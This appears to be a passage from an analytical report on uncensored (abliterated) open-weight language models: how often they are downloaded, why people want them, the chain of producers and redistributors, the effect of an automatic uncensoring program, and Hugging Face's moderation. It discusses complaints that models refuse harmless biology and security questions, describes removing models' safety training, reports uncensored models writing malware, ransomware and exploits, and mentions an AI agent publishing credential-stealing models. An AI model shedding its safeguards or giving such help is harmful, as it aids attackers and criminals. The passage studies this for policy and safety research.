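The 2.04 billion downloads in the last row are Lambert and Brand's total for prominent language models. They counted six months later than Sokhansanj, so the true ratio in September 2025 was above 2.1%. Automated downloads probably distort the ratio more than this gap does, because few test scripts would fetch an uncensored derivative. If scripts made four fifths of the downloads of originals and none of the downloads of uncensored models, the ratio among the remaining downloads would be about 10% instead of 2%. Uncensored models probably account for between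 2% and 10% of the language models that people deliberately download, but this range is based on rough assumptions and could easily be wrong.

Even the top of that range would leave uncensored models far behind the originals, but they compare better with other uploads. In Lin and colleagues' data, 7.9% of uncensored models had more than 10,000 downloads, whereas in August 2026 only 14.4% of all models on Hugging Face had at least 200. Some of the difference is due to the many abandoned experiments on the platform that nobody expected to be popular. Still, an uploader who wants an audience may do better with an uncensored derivative than with an ordinary one. Selection among derivatives could therefore favour the loss of refusals even while most people run models that still refuse.

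A few accounts supply most of the downloads. According to Sokhansanj, the top five accounts had 60.6% of downloads and the top twenty had 85.8%. The largest account had 18.5% of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads. (The paper's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, but that would be about 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top twenty.) Many of the top accounts mainly convert models that other people uncensored.

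Some of the download figures conflict. Sokhansanj reports 2.76 million downloads for all GGUF repositories whose details were clear enough to analyse, but 9.2 million for the largest account, which publishes in that format. Perhaps one number covers the last month and the other covers the models' whole lifetimes. Either way, the finding that users of uncensored models prefer uncompressed files is doubtful.

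### Where new uncensored models come from

The number of abliterated models grew about tenfold between 2024 and May 2026. Hugging Face as a whole grew roughly fourfold from June 2024, so their share of the platform rose by much less than tenfold. Some of the increase may also have come from people switching from older ways of uncensoring a model.

In Sokhansanj's data, uncensored models tended to arrive in waves after major original releases, and their growth slowed in 2025, when fewer notable originals appeared. The models they were derived from also changed with the market. The share derived from Qwen models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, and the share derived from Gemma models rose from 4.2% to 11.9%.

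This suggests that people mostly uncensor whichever models are new and popular, instead of building long lines of descendants from models that are already uncensored. In the full Price equation, much of the spread therefore belongs to the term for modification, because the parent model refuses and its child doesn't. People have to remove refusal again from each new generation of original models. If they stopped, uncensored models would become rarer, because developers keep training new models to refuse.

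### Why people want them

Nobody can see what people ask a model that runs on their own computer. Researchers rely on what uploaders write, what applications offer and what people say in public. Lin and colleagues searched the models' descriptions for 61 tags that indicate a purpose. Many models had more than one:

| Stated purpose | Models |
|---|---:|
| General uncensored content | 5,056 |
| Sexual or other adult role-play | 3,446 |
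| Sexual content | 2,411 |
| Adult storytelling | 2,369 |
| Violent content | 832 |
| Unrestricted coding | 807 |
| Offensive cybersecurity | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |
| Hateful or insulting speech | 238 |
| Self-harm and mental health | 237 |

Sex and fiction are prominent partly because Lin and colleagues found many of the models by searching for words such as "NSFW" and "lewd". The table also shows what uploaders advertised, and users may have wanted the models for other purposes.

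Paying users are stronger evidence of demand for sexual fiction. Lin and colleagues identified 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models, including 37 for adult role-play and eight for adult storytelling. One of them, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and offered subscriptions from $19.99 to $99.99 a month. In its public discussions, the researchers found 183 accounts that reported paying. These findings show that a market exists but not its share of all use, because two of the seven directories the researchers searched listed only adult chatbots. Some of this content is also illegal. Muah.AI had rules against role-play involving child sexual abuse, but some users tried to get around them.

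Annoyance at needless refusals is harder to measure, though complaints are easy to find. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, reports that customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about biology and cybersecurity. The start-up Abliteration appears to be targeting such customers by selling access to a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, with most of the refusals removed. A company expecting to make money from fewer refusals is some evidence of demand, but Wright gives no sales figures. Complaints about a closed model also don't show how many people then downloaded an uncensored one.

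Security researchers have a plausible need for models without safety training, because testing a computer system often means writing code that could attack it. Abliteration advertises its model for offensive cybersecurity and for testing AI agents, though an advertisement for hacking tools attracts attackers as well as defenders. Noam Schwartz, whose company Alice sells AI security services, told NPR that models without safeguards can help to catch criminals and study cyberattacks. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska, said that police might use one to simulate an attack. These accounts of what the models can do for professionals are credible, but nobody has counted how many professionals use them.

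Some people object to refusals on principle. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a program for uncensoring models, told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, which creates "a stifling intellectual climate". He also fears that powerful people will have unrestricted models while everyone else goes without. Such objections could lead someone to uncensor a model without having any use for the result, but one developer's motives are weak evidence about the people who download it.

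Curiosity is probably a common reason for downloading uncensored models, but there is almost no evidence about it. Someone who asks a model a few shocking questions and then deletes it adds as much to the download count as someone who uses it every day for a year. A survey could distinguish curious users from regular ones if people answered honestly.

### How much of the demand is criminal?

Researchers have documented criminal use, but not how common it is. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up an uncensored model or recommended particular ones. The main purposes were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. Thirty-two is a small number for three forums, although criminals may have better places to discuss their tools.

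Broad definitions make the problem look larger. The abstract of Lin and colleagues' paper mentions hundreds of malicious applications, but their tables list 57, of which 43 are web applications and 14 are open-source projects. All 14 projects were for adult role-play or storytelling. The researchers found 229 open-source applications in total and described most as benign. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* gives a higher figure, classifying 25% of 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, but an AI model did the classifying and nobody checked a sample by hand.

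Reports of violent uses are rarer still. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research a bombing. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 cases in which AI helped with a real plot or attack, linked to more than 70 deaths. The cases involved at least 11 tools, and Hadley doesn't say how many involved uncensored models. They show that attackers use AI, but not that they prefer uncensored models.

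Hadley argues for taking the threat seriously on grounds that don't depend on these numbers. Terrorists have historically favoured technology that is cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and an uncensored model on a private computer is all three. It also requires no account and leaves no record with any company. Hadley concludes that such a model is close to ideal for terrorists. That is a good reason to expect more of them to use one, though ordinary chatbots are even simpler and, as the benchmark showed, often helpful.

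To test the objection that the same information is already on the internet, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run the equivalent web searches and compared the results with each model's answers. For 15 of the 27 models, at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons went beyond the search results. Only two of the 27 were uncensored, so at least 13 of the 15 still had their safety training. Uncensoring a model makes it give dangerous help more reliably, but people could sometimes get such help from models with safety training.

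### Harm or fewer refusals?

The evidence fits a demand for fewer refusals better than a demand for harm. Most stated purposes are general use or fiction, and criminals make up a small part of the public record. The sources can't rule out a larger hidden group of criminals, who have more reason than other users to conceal what they do.

Abliteration's product also suggests that a model can sell without having every refusal removed. According to the company, its models still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Customers may not want such content, or the company may fear the legal and public consequences. The company can enforce these limits because it runs the models on its own servers.

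A better test would measure whether people still choose uncensored models when the original rarely refuses harmless requests. If needless refusals drive the demand, developers could reduce it by making their models less cautious about fiction, medicine and security, while keeping the refusals that matter most. Sokhansanj similarly proposes models that adapt to the values of different communities or individuals. The studies measured how often models comply with harmful requests but didn't measure how often the originals refuse reasonable ones, so they can't show how much demand would fall if models were less cautious.

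Uncensored models can be harmful even if few people want them for harmful purposes. Someone may uncensor a model to write sexual fiction, but the file they upload will often help with other things too. In Lin and colleagues' tests, uncensored models responded to 89% of prompts about malware and only 40% of those about adult content, even though many of them advertise adult content. Similarly, breeding animals for one trait can change others. People who want a model for fiction may unintentionally be supplying one to criminals, which is easier when everyone downloads from the same public site.

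Boudry's many breeders may have different tastes, but they largely agree in preferring models that refuse less. Novelists, security testers and fraudsters all benefit from fewer refusals, even though they want different things and uploaders make specialized models for each group.

### What losing refusals says about other traits

Abliteration is meant to remove only a model's refusals and leave its other abilities unchanged. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested this by comparing one Gemma model and one Qwen model with abliterated versions made by the same uploader. Each of the four models made 5,400 predictions of whether the price of a Polish share would rise or fall over the coming week, using identical background material. The original models never refused this task, so any difference between the versions had to be a side effect of abliteration.

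The abliterated Gemma predicted a market rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the abliterated Qwen 7.4 points more often. Both wrote longer criticisms of their own predictions and used fewer words that expressed uncertainty. However, the confidence they stated on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.008 in Gemma and rose by 0.109 in Qwen. None of the models could predict the market, so the optimism didn't reflect better judgement.

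An earlier pilot had a different main result, which Fafuła traced to mismatched quantization. An outdated file that came with the abliterated Gemma also garbled the model's instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run and repeated it. A user who just downloads a model and tries it could easily miss both problems. The final study covers only two model families, one uploader and one unusual task, but it shows that people who choose a model for its lack of refusals can also get changes they didn't choose.

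Fafuła didn't test deception or self-preservation, the traits that matter most in the argument over feral AI. The studies of uncensored models by Sokhansanj, Lin and colleagues, and Tech Against Terrorism measured compliance with harmful requests. High compliance could even be evidence against some kinds of self-preservation, since a model that does whatever its user asks will presumably also accept being switched off. But the danger from an uncensored model then depends largely on its user, because it may also be more willing to deceive someone else, or to copy itself to another machine, if its user tells it to.

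Users would also select differently on honesty and willingness to be switched off than on refusals. A user who dislikes a refusal notices it at once and can switch to another model within minutes, but users can't deliberately select against deception they don't detect. The spread of uncensored models shows that people will remove a trait that gets in their way. It doesn't show that they would remove these two traits, because both are usually convenient for the user.

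Researchers could find out whether uncensoring itself affects these traits by running existing tests for deception and resistance to shutdown on the original and uncensored versions of the same models. Fafuła's design would work for this with different questions. The tests would have to use tasks that the original doesn't refuse, because otherwise the loss of refusals would be hard to distinguish from a change in honesty.

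## Who decides which derivatives become easy to use?

Many people prefer models that refuse less, but most of them run a version that someone else has altered, compressed and put where their software can find it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right that copying decisions are dispersed if thousands of unconnected people do each of these jobs. But if a handful of accounts do any one of them, those accounts influence what everyone else can conveniently copy.

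### How 10a Labs traced uncensored models

The most detailed evidence is about uncensored models. In September 2026 the AI security company 10a Labs published *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, which traces them from the accounts that make them to the applications that use them. The researchers searched Hugging Face for 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and added everything published by 15 prolific accounts, for a total of 17,727 repositories from January 2024 to early March 2026. They used GPT-5 to sort these, and it rejected 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed versions, 547 merges and 178 datasets that the researchers call malicious.

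In this study, a "producer" is an account that removed a model's refusals itself, and an "original" is the resulting model. A similar search of GitHub, the main site for sharing software, narrowed 44,705 candidates to 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model.

Nobody checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions by hand, so its error rate is unknown. The search also missed models with inconspicuous names and anything on private servers or other platforms. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so the search probably missed many Chinese and Japanese applications. Most importantly, the study counts repositories rather than downloads, so a compressed version that nobody uses counts as much as a popular one.

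### Many producers, few redistributors

10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. Production is widely spread. About 61% of producers published a single model, and the 22 most productive accounts made 31% of the originals. Redistribution is much more concentrated. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed versions: mradermacher with 2,905 (36%), Triangle104 with 936 (11%) and RichardErkhov with 364 (4%).

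Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses for downloads. It is the sum of the squared market shares, and its inverse,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

is the number of equally large firms that would give the same concentration. For compressed versions of uncensored models, the sum is between 0.14 and 0.15, so N is about 7. By this measure, the thousand or so redistributors are as concentrated as seven accounts of equal size.

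Even seven may be too many. In November 2024, RichardErkhov started a discussion called *Join the force* on mradermacher's request board, proposing that the two accounts stop competing and offering the use of a server. Mradermacher accepted and welcomed RichardErkhov to "team mradermacher". If the two count as one group, N falls below six. But they shared hardware more than decisions, and still had different ideas about which models to convert.

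Only 24% of producer accounts also redistribute, but the overlap between people is probably greater because one person can work through several accounts. For example, the profile of nicoboss describes its owner as a member of team mradermacher and lists a series of abliterated models under the owner's own name. Counted by account, nicoboss appears as a producer and mradermacher as a separate redistributor.

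Each original has 2.4 compressed versions on average, but redistributors compress some producers' models far more often than others. They made about 1,800 versions of the 192 originals from one account, huihui-ai, or about nine each, compared with an average of 1.9 for everyone else's originals. The largest redistributor, mradermacher, tends to publish two repositories per model, so its 2,905 repositories contain only about 1,450 different models. That is about 42% of the number of originals, which suggests that even mradermacher skips more than half of them.

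### Answering requests and choosing

A redistributor who converts only the models people request follows user demand, but one who chooses which models to convert can change which traits become common, even if users' preferences stay the same.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new derivatives are uncensored. If a redistributor converts all 1,000 into easy-to-use versions, 10% of those versions will be uncensored. If it has room for only 200 and converts the uncensored models first, the share will be 50%. If it converts only the models people request, the share will depend on how many of the requests are for uncensored models, and may be higher or lower than 10%.

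10a Labs says some redistributors run pipelines driven by requests, and gives mradermacher's public board as an example. But when sin2piusc asked in *Info* whether people had requested all 5,401 of the account's models, mradermacher replied that "most of those are not requests". By November 2024 the account had 11,687 repositories, or roughly 5,800 models, and the board had just passed 400 threads, so each thread would have had to name about 14 models to account for them all. Requests may matter more now, since the board had 2,448 threads by May 2026, when Tralalabs posted there in *Quant dis one plsss*.

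Mradermacher looked through new releases and picked the ones that seemed worthwhile. In the discussion with RichardErkhov, mradermacher mentioned a list of about 30,000 models the account had not converted. If that list was roughly complete, the account had converted about one model in six. A teammate admired mradermacher's ability to tell almost instantly whether a model was any good. Mradermacher worried about being "the single bottleneck in queueing".

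Such quick decisions have to rely on superficial clues. In *these look worth while*, wozat suggested some models, and mradermacher queued them but admitted that their names alone would not have made them seem worth converting. Mradermacher also tends to avoid models whose names aren't unique, because people discussing a model online usually leave out the account that made it. A model's name can therefore affect its fitness without changing the model's behaviour.

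People can easily mistake this kind of selection for demand. In *i am curious*, DreadPoor asked who had requested a compressed version of a model so new that it might have produced only gibberish. Another user checked the public queue and said that mradermacher had probably picked the model by hand, ahead of 3,459 others that nobody had requested either.

Requests aren't a pure measure of demand either, because some come from the people who made the models. In the 2026 request *Lost Granite, Qwen and Gemma 4 Sheep*, DavidAU listed five models from their own account, one labelled uncensored, and got the answer "It's queued!" DavidAU is among the most productive accounts in the 10a Labs data. The study reports no explicit coordination between producers and redistributors, but a producer who asks for a conversion and gets it is loosely coordinating with the redistributor. Asking takes the producer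 almost no effort, and it doesn't show that anyone else wanted the models.

Most redistributors who take requests set conditions. The account behind *EXL3 Quantization Requests* considers a model's popularity, the technical difficulty and the available computing power. *Model Requests*, another request page, accepts models of up to 11 billion parameters and prefers those for role-play and creative writing. A fan of role-play who runs such a service will tend to make role-play models easier to get, even with no objection to other models.

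Limited resources make some selection unavoidable, and small models are much easier to fit in. Mradermacher's service is essentially free to users and relies partly on computers lent by other volunteers. According to the discussion with RichardErkhov, converting a 70-billion-parameter model could take up to 700 gigabytes of disk space. The team also tried to avoid running one demanding step at night because a volunteer's machine ran on solar power.

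RichardErkhov comes closest to not selecting at all. Erkhov, who was still at school, listed "Can I like... quant everything?" as a personal interest on Hugging Face. At the other extreme, 10a Labs reports that Triangle104 picked models whose names or descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. This direct selection for the loss of refusals accounted for 11% of the compressed versions.

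The study also reports each redistributor's "selectivity", the percentage of its output that is uncensored, but at least two of these numbers must be wrong. It gives 80% for mradermacher. If that account's 2,905 uncensored repositories were 80% of its output, it would have had about 3,600 repositories in total, but it had more than three times as many in 2024, so the true figure is at most 25%. The study gives 6% for RichardErkhov, although 364 of more than 26,000 models is 1.4%. Perhaps the researchers divided by the number of repositories their own search found. mradermacher, the largest redistributor of uncensored models, mainly converts other kinds of models.

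### What happened when uncensoring became automatic

In late 2025 a new program let people without specialist knowledge uncensor a model automatically. Its developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that criminal use is simply a consequence of AI models being tools. The release is a natural experiment because it made uncensored models much easier to produce at a known time without directly changing anything else in the chain.

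Producers published about 89 originals a month before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The program made 132 originals in November 2025, its first month in the data, and 54% of new originals in early 2026. The number of producers rose from about 640 to 1,055 over the same four and a half months, a gain of about 92 a month, compared with 29 a month before the release.

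Automation also seems to have encouraged people to keep publishing models. About 49% of the program's users published only one model, compared with 69–75% of people who used fine-tuning, even though the program's users had only a few months to publish a second. One account used the program on 72 families of base models in 79 days.

The program probably didn't cause the entire increase. If it made about 54% of the 338 originals a month, the other 155 or so were made with other methods or had no stated method, and 155 is still well above the average of 89. Some of the 155 may be unlabelled uses of the same program, since 21% of all originals don't include information about how they were made. New base models could also have attracted more producers, and the rate may already have been rising during the period that averaged 89.

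A general boom in local models is a less likely explanation. According to Delangue (2026), the head of Hugging Face, users created about 5,100 new GGUF models a month from October to February, and the number jumped only in March, when the 10a Labs data end. The comparison is imperfect because GGUF models are conversions, not originals. But if interest in local models had suddenly multiplied in November, conversions would probably have risen too.

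In Price equation terms, the program mostly increased modification, but it may also have made selection more important. When producers publish almost four times as many originals, redistributors with limited time and disk space must expand or skip more of them. The program has also become a point of concentration. By early 2026, more than half of new uncensored models depended on it, although Weidmann, who wrote it, objects that a few companies decide what AI may say.

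### From a repository to an application

The main inference in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* is that most application developers will use an uploaded model only after someone has compressed it and listed it in a registry such as Ollama, from which software can fetch it by name.

In mid-2024, GitHub users created about 30 applications a month based on uncensored models. By late 2025, they were creating 140–188 a month. The growth accelerated in mid-2025, months before automation increased the supply of originals, so the new supply can't have started it. 10a Labs attributes the acceleration to improvements in distribution through Ollama, which appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications. Downloading directly from Hugging Face appears in the instructions for only 14%.

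Applications also use a narrow range of models. A single family, Dolphin, powers 499 of the 1,643 applications, or 30%. The study's main explanation is that Dolphin is available by default in Ollama's registry, so a developer can add it with one command. Dolphin's creator also has 1,566 repositories on Hugging Face, some of them compressed versions, and so doesn't depend on mradermacher to make the models easy to use.

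Some of these developers may not have specifically wanted an uncensored model. About 16% of the applications process documents, a task for which refusals are rarely much of a problem. Their developers may have taken whichever model was easiest to install, or one that a tutorial used. A default can spread a trait even among people who don't care about it.

The study offers some evidence that registries matter, but stronger evidence that more uploads don't automatically lead to more applications. It doesn't identify what changed at Ollama in mid-2025 or measure the change. Among other changes at the time, AI coding tools were improving, which may have increased the number of small applications of every kind. The study also gives no monthly count of applications for early 2026, when uploads of uncensored models peaked at 879–1,077 a month, so it can't rule out a delayed increase in applications.

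Dolphin could also have become popular before Ollama listed it. A registry has good reason to list models that people already want, and the listing may then have added to an existing lead. To separate these effects, researchers could compare the growth of applications that use Dolphin, before and after its listing, with that of applications that use similar models Ollama didn't list. They could also check applications based on ordinary local models. If those grew just as fast, the growth would reflect the popularity of local AI in general.

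Ollama can fetch compressed models from Hugging Face, so a model doesn't need a listing in Ollama's own registry. But a listing saves developers from having to find the model and choose among versions, and many seem to value that convenience.

Dolphin leads by number of applications, but huihui-ai's models may well reach more people. The 109 applications that use huihui-ai's models, out of 1,643 in total, have 4,264 of the about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). Developers of popular applications also help select which derivatives spread, since their users usually accept the model that comes with the application. For example, 110 of the applications mention the messaging service Telegram, where people can talk to a model without installing it or knowing its name.

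### A commercial model that volunteers spread

Companies also take part in this chain. Venice.ai sells access to 144 models, including well-known closed ones and several it advertises as uncensored. It commissioned Dolphin's creator to make an uncensored version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Venice says this version refuses only 2.2% of requests.

Volunteers then made 73 compressed versions of it, about thirty times the average for an uncensored original. The volunteers included mradermacher, Triangle104 and bartowski, another well-known redistributor. On GitHub, 77 repositories use either this model or Venice's API. These projects range from chatbots and coding assistants to at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot made for criminals.

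Venice paid for the model, so a company decided on commercial grounds that it would exist. But volunteers with no obligation to Venice chose to make it easy to run on home computers. Their work may have given Venice publicity, though someone who runs the model at home doesn't need to pay for the API. Venice also sells access to a version of GLM 4.7 Flash, a Chinese model, that was uncensored with Weidmann's program, a tool from the hobbyist community.

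### Do ordinary derivatives follow the same pattern?

10a Labs studied only uncensored models, which are a small part of what redistributors convert. In May 2026, Delangue counted 176,000 public GGUF models on Hugging Face. Even if all 8,164 compressed versions in the study were GGUF files, they would be less than 5% of that total.

Download data are better for ordinary models, and they also show concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* reports that one account, lmstudio-community, had 16.4% of all downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025, more than DeepSeek and Qwen combined (14.2%). The paper compares such intermediaries to cloud providers because they turn models that few people could run into files that many people can.

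The account belongs to LM Studio, which makes a popular program for running models locally. LM Studio started the collection to provide GGUF files of "new & noteworthy models" quickly, and recruited bartowski, who uses the title "Official model curator," to help choose them. The page for LM Studio's *Qwen3 4B GGUF*, for instance, credits Qwen with the model and bartowski with the conversion. LM Studio openly describes the job as choosing models, while mradermacher's request board could give the impression that the job is mainly to fulfill requests.

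LM Studio can also influence users' choices inside its program. According to Hugging Face, the program highlights the compressed version it recommends for the user's hardware. LM Studio's release notes (2025) describe a "Staff Picks" list that combines a model's different formats into one entry. Other programs have curated lists too. LocalAI's gallery, for example, offers Llama 3.2 1B in Q4_K_M, the same 4-bit format that Ollama prefers by default.

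It is harder to say how much these choices change what people use. Many of the models that LM Studio highlights come from famous developers and would have found users anyway. If LM Studio had left out Qwen3 4B, someone else would surely have converted it, and most interested users would have found that version. A curator probably has more influence over an obscure fine-tune, because many users effectively can't use a model that has no compressed version.

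Obscure models depend more on volunteers such as mradermacher and RichardErkhov. RichardErkhov's account had more than 26,000 models when 10a Labs collected its data, and mradermacher's had 11,687 repositories in late 2024. Together, these would be about a fifth of Delangue's total if they were all GGUF repositories. Some of RichardErkhov's are probably in other formats, but mradermacher's account must have grown since 2024, so a fifth is a reasonable rough estimate. The two accounts had 40% of the compressed versions of uncensored models, so redistribution of ordinary models is probably also concentrated, but somewhat less.

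Lambert and Brand can't answer this question because their counts of derivatives leave out conversions for local use. Their data do show that people who modify ordinary models mostly start from a few base models. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tunes and adaptations started from Qwen models. Meta's Llama led with 44% in August 2024, so modification can stay concentrated even when the leading base model changes.

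The pattern probably holds for ordinary derivatives too, with many people modifying models and few making them easy to use, but the most influential redistributors are likely to be different. Companies that make the programs people use, along with the curators they appoint, have the most influence over popular ordinary models. Volunteers matter more for uncensored and obscure models. A study like the one by 10a Labs could test this fairly easily if it took a random sample of ordinary fine-tunes and counted downloads as well as repositories.

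### How many parties have real influence?

To compare the stages, the table shows the smallest number of parties that account for half of the activity at each one for uncensored models.

| Stage | Parties in the data | Fewest that account for half |
|---|---:|---|
| Supplying the base model | Not counted | 2 developers, Meta and Alibaba |
| Removing the refusals | At least 1,055 accounts | 40–170 accounts |
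| Providing the program for this, early 2026 | Not counted | 1 developer |
| Making compressed versions | At least 1,011 accounts | 3 accounts, in two groups |
| Building applications | 1,643 applications | Unknown |

Llama and Qwen models together were the starting point for about 60% of the repositories. The range for producers is wide because 10a Labs doesn't give a number for every account, but its totals rule out anything much below 40 or above 170. The study doesn't include the number of application developers, but it shows that they rely heavily on a few suppliers. Dolphin and huihui-ai provide the models for 37% of applications, and Ollama appears in the instructions of 43%.

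These numbers measure output, but downloads would better measure influence. Sokhansanj found that downloads of uncensored models are also concentrated in a small share of accounts, but didn't separate producers from redistributors, so the data can't show which group matters more to users.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are right about the number of people who choose how to modify models, but mostly wrong about the number who make them convenient to use. A few people and companies make a large share of the decisions about which variants ordinary users will easily find. This makes the process closer to breeding than it would be with thousands of equal selectors. But breeders normally know their animals, whereas mradermacher often had little more than a model's name to go on, and RichardErkhov wanted to convert everything.

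Redistributors' influence also depends on few other people bothering to do the same work. When sin2piusc said they wanted mradermacher's job, mradermacher answered, "You can have that job any time, I don't have a monopoly." The files and the conversion software are public, so a redistributor who ignores a model can't stop someone else from converting it. Meta and Alibaba are much harder to replace, since a competitor would have to train a base model of similar quality.

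## Can hosting platforms stop a derivative from spreading?

The largest redistributors of uncensored models publish through Hugging Face, and so do the people whose models they convert. Hugging Face, unlike any redistributor, can therefore make a model unavailable at its usual address for everyone, including programs that fetch it automatically. How much this slows the model's spread depends on who already has a copy and how hard others will look for one.

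### What the rules forbid

Hugging Face's content policy dates from April 2025, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to it by October 2026. The policy bans sexual material involving minors and sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown. It also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code" and, in a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems". The policy also lets Hugging Face act, case by case, against content outside its listed categories.

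None of these clauses mentions models that no longer refuse requests. The clause about malicious code could be read broadly enough to ban almost every capable coding model, since users can usually get such a model to write something harmful. Hugging Face's practice is closer to a narrow reading, which covers only files that contain malware and models made to produce it.

The company can delete or disable a model, suspend the uploader's account, or "unrank" the model. ConductAtlas doesn't define "unrank", but it presumably means showing the model lower in search results or leaving it out of rankings. Users can prompt enforcement by reporting a repository, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page. The uploader and anyone who wants a copy can therefore see the complaint before the company acts on it.

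### One removal among thousands

Hugging Face acts quickly when a file would attack the person who downloads it. On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog found an AI agent publishing fake models that stole login details. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Three days later another researcher published a scan of all 3.27 million public models that found five malicious GGUF repositories. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that they had 2,428 downloads before Hugging Face disabled them. One copy was still available on Ollama, so even the removal of a clearly harmful file did not carry over from one platform to another.

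Most uncensored models stay online. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of Weidmann's uncensoring program), according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, published in the AI publication Transformer. This count is probably too low, since a wider search in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* had already found about 12,000 relevant repositories by March.

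Stokel-Walker identified one removal, in early October, when Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name described it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader, Audnai, still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in Audnai's own tests. Users must accept conditions before downloading it.

Labels alone don't seem to explain why Hugging Face removed one model and kept the other. Only the removed model had a name indicating an offensive purpose, but another uploader's GLM-5.3 derivative was still up in November, described on its page as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its creators claim they tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and not the others. Perhaps someone had reported only the removed model.

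If Hugging Face judges models by their labels, its removals are a weak form of selection. An uploader can rename a model in a minute without touching the weights, so the policy would favour models with discreet names without changing how they behave. That behaviour matters more than it did a year or two ago. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, once its safety training was removed, complied with every harmful request in a separate set.

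Vague wording can't fully explain what stays up, because Hugging Face also hosts models that plainly break its rules. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* stressed consent, yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities. In July 2026, AI Forensics (2026) reported on the platform as a source of such images. Seven of the nine image-editing tools it tested produced fake nudes without any attempt to get around safeguards, according to OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026).

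### What Nvidia's purchase could change

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, as Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reported. The sale isn't complete, but it is expected to close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve, according to Channelchek's *Nvidia Just Made Its Second-Biggest Acquisition Ever*.

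Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would remain "an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem" and that developers wouldn't need Nvidia's hardware to use it (both quoted in DBTA's *NVIDIA Acquires Hugging Face for $12.93 Billion*). The promises address a worry that Nvidia might shut out its competitors. Three of them, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm, had invested in Hugging Face's latest funding round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (2026). Neither promise covers how Nvidia would treat models without safety training.

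Nvidia has reasons both to allow derivatives and to restrict them. It sells the hardware on which people run open-weight models, so it benefits from a large and varied supply of them. But it has more to lose than a start-up if a hosted model contributes to a disaster, and governments have more ways to pressure it.

Nvidia warned that government restrictions on open-source AI or on Chinese models could harm the business, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face*. If Hugging Face had to stop hosting Chinese models and their derivatives, it would lose far more uncensored models than it has ever removed under its content policy. 10a Labs traced 38% of uncensored repositories to Chinese base models, and the share among new ones has been 43% to 55% since spring 2025. Existing downloads and copies on Chinese platforms would remain.

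### After Triangle104 disappeared

Triangle104 had published 936 compressed versions of uncensored models, more than any other account except mradermacher. Sometime after early March 2026, the account and all its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed them or why, so Triangle104 may have deleted them voluntarily.

According to 10a Labs, copies of the models still exist elsewhere. This is plausible because Triangle104 mostly published conversions of other people's models. The originals were in their makers' repositories, and other redistributors had often converted them already. Excluding Triangle104's files leaves 7,228 of the 8,164 compressed versions in the study, about two for each original.

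The loss was also smaller than the number 936 suggests. Triangle104 gave each level of compression its own repository. Triangle104's *Code* collection, for example, listed six repositories for a single Qwen coding model. If the account treated uncensored models in the same way, its 936 repositories held only about 160 different models. (The average of 2.4 compressed versions per original is inflated for the same reason, since some of those versions differ only in how strongly someone compressed them.)

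However, 10a Labs doesn't report how many of Triangle104's models still have a compressed version from someone else. The popular ones almost certainly do. An obscure model that only Triangle104 had converted may now exist only as a large original that few people can run at home. 10a Labs could check this by looking up the models' names in its own data.

The disappearance also affected people who had no interest in uncensored models. One of the Qwen coding files showed about 1,400 downloads, and any program that fetched it from Triangle104's address would have stopped working until someone pointed it to another copy.

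### Civitai and the deepfake models

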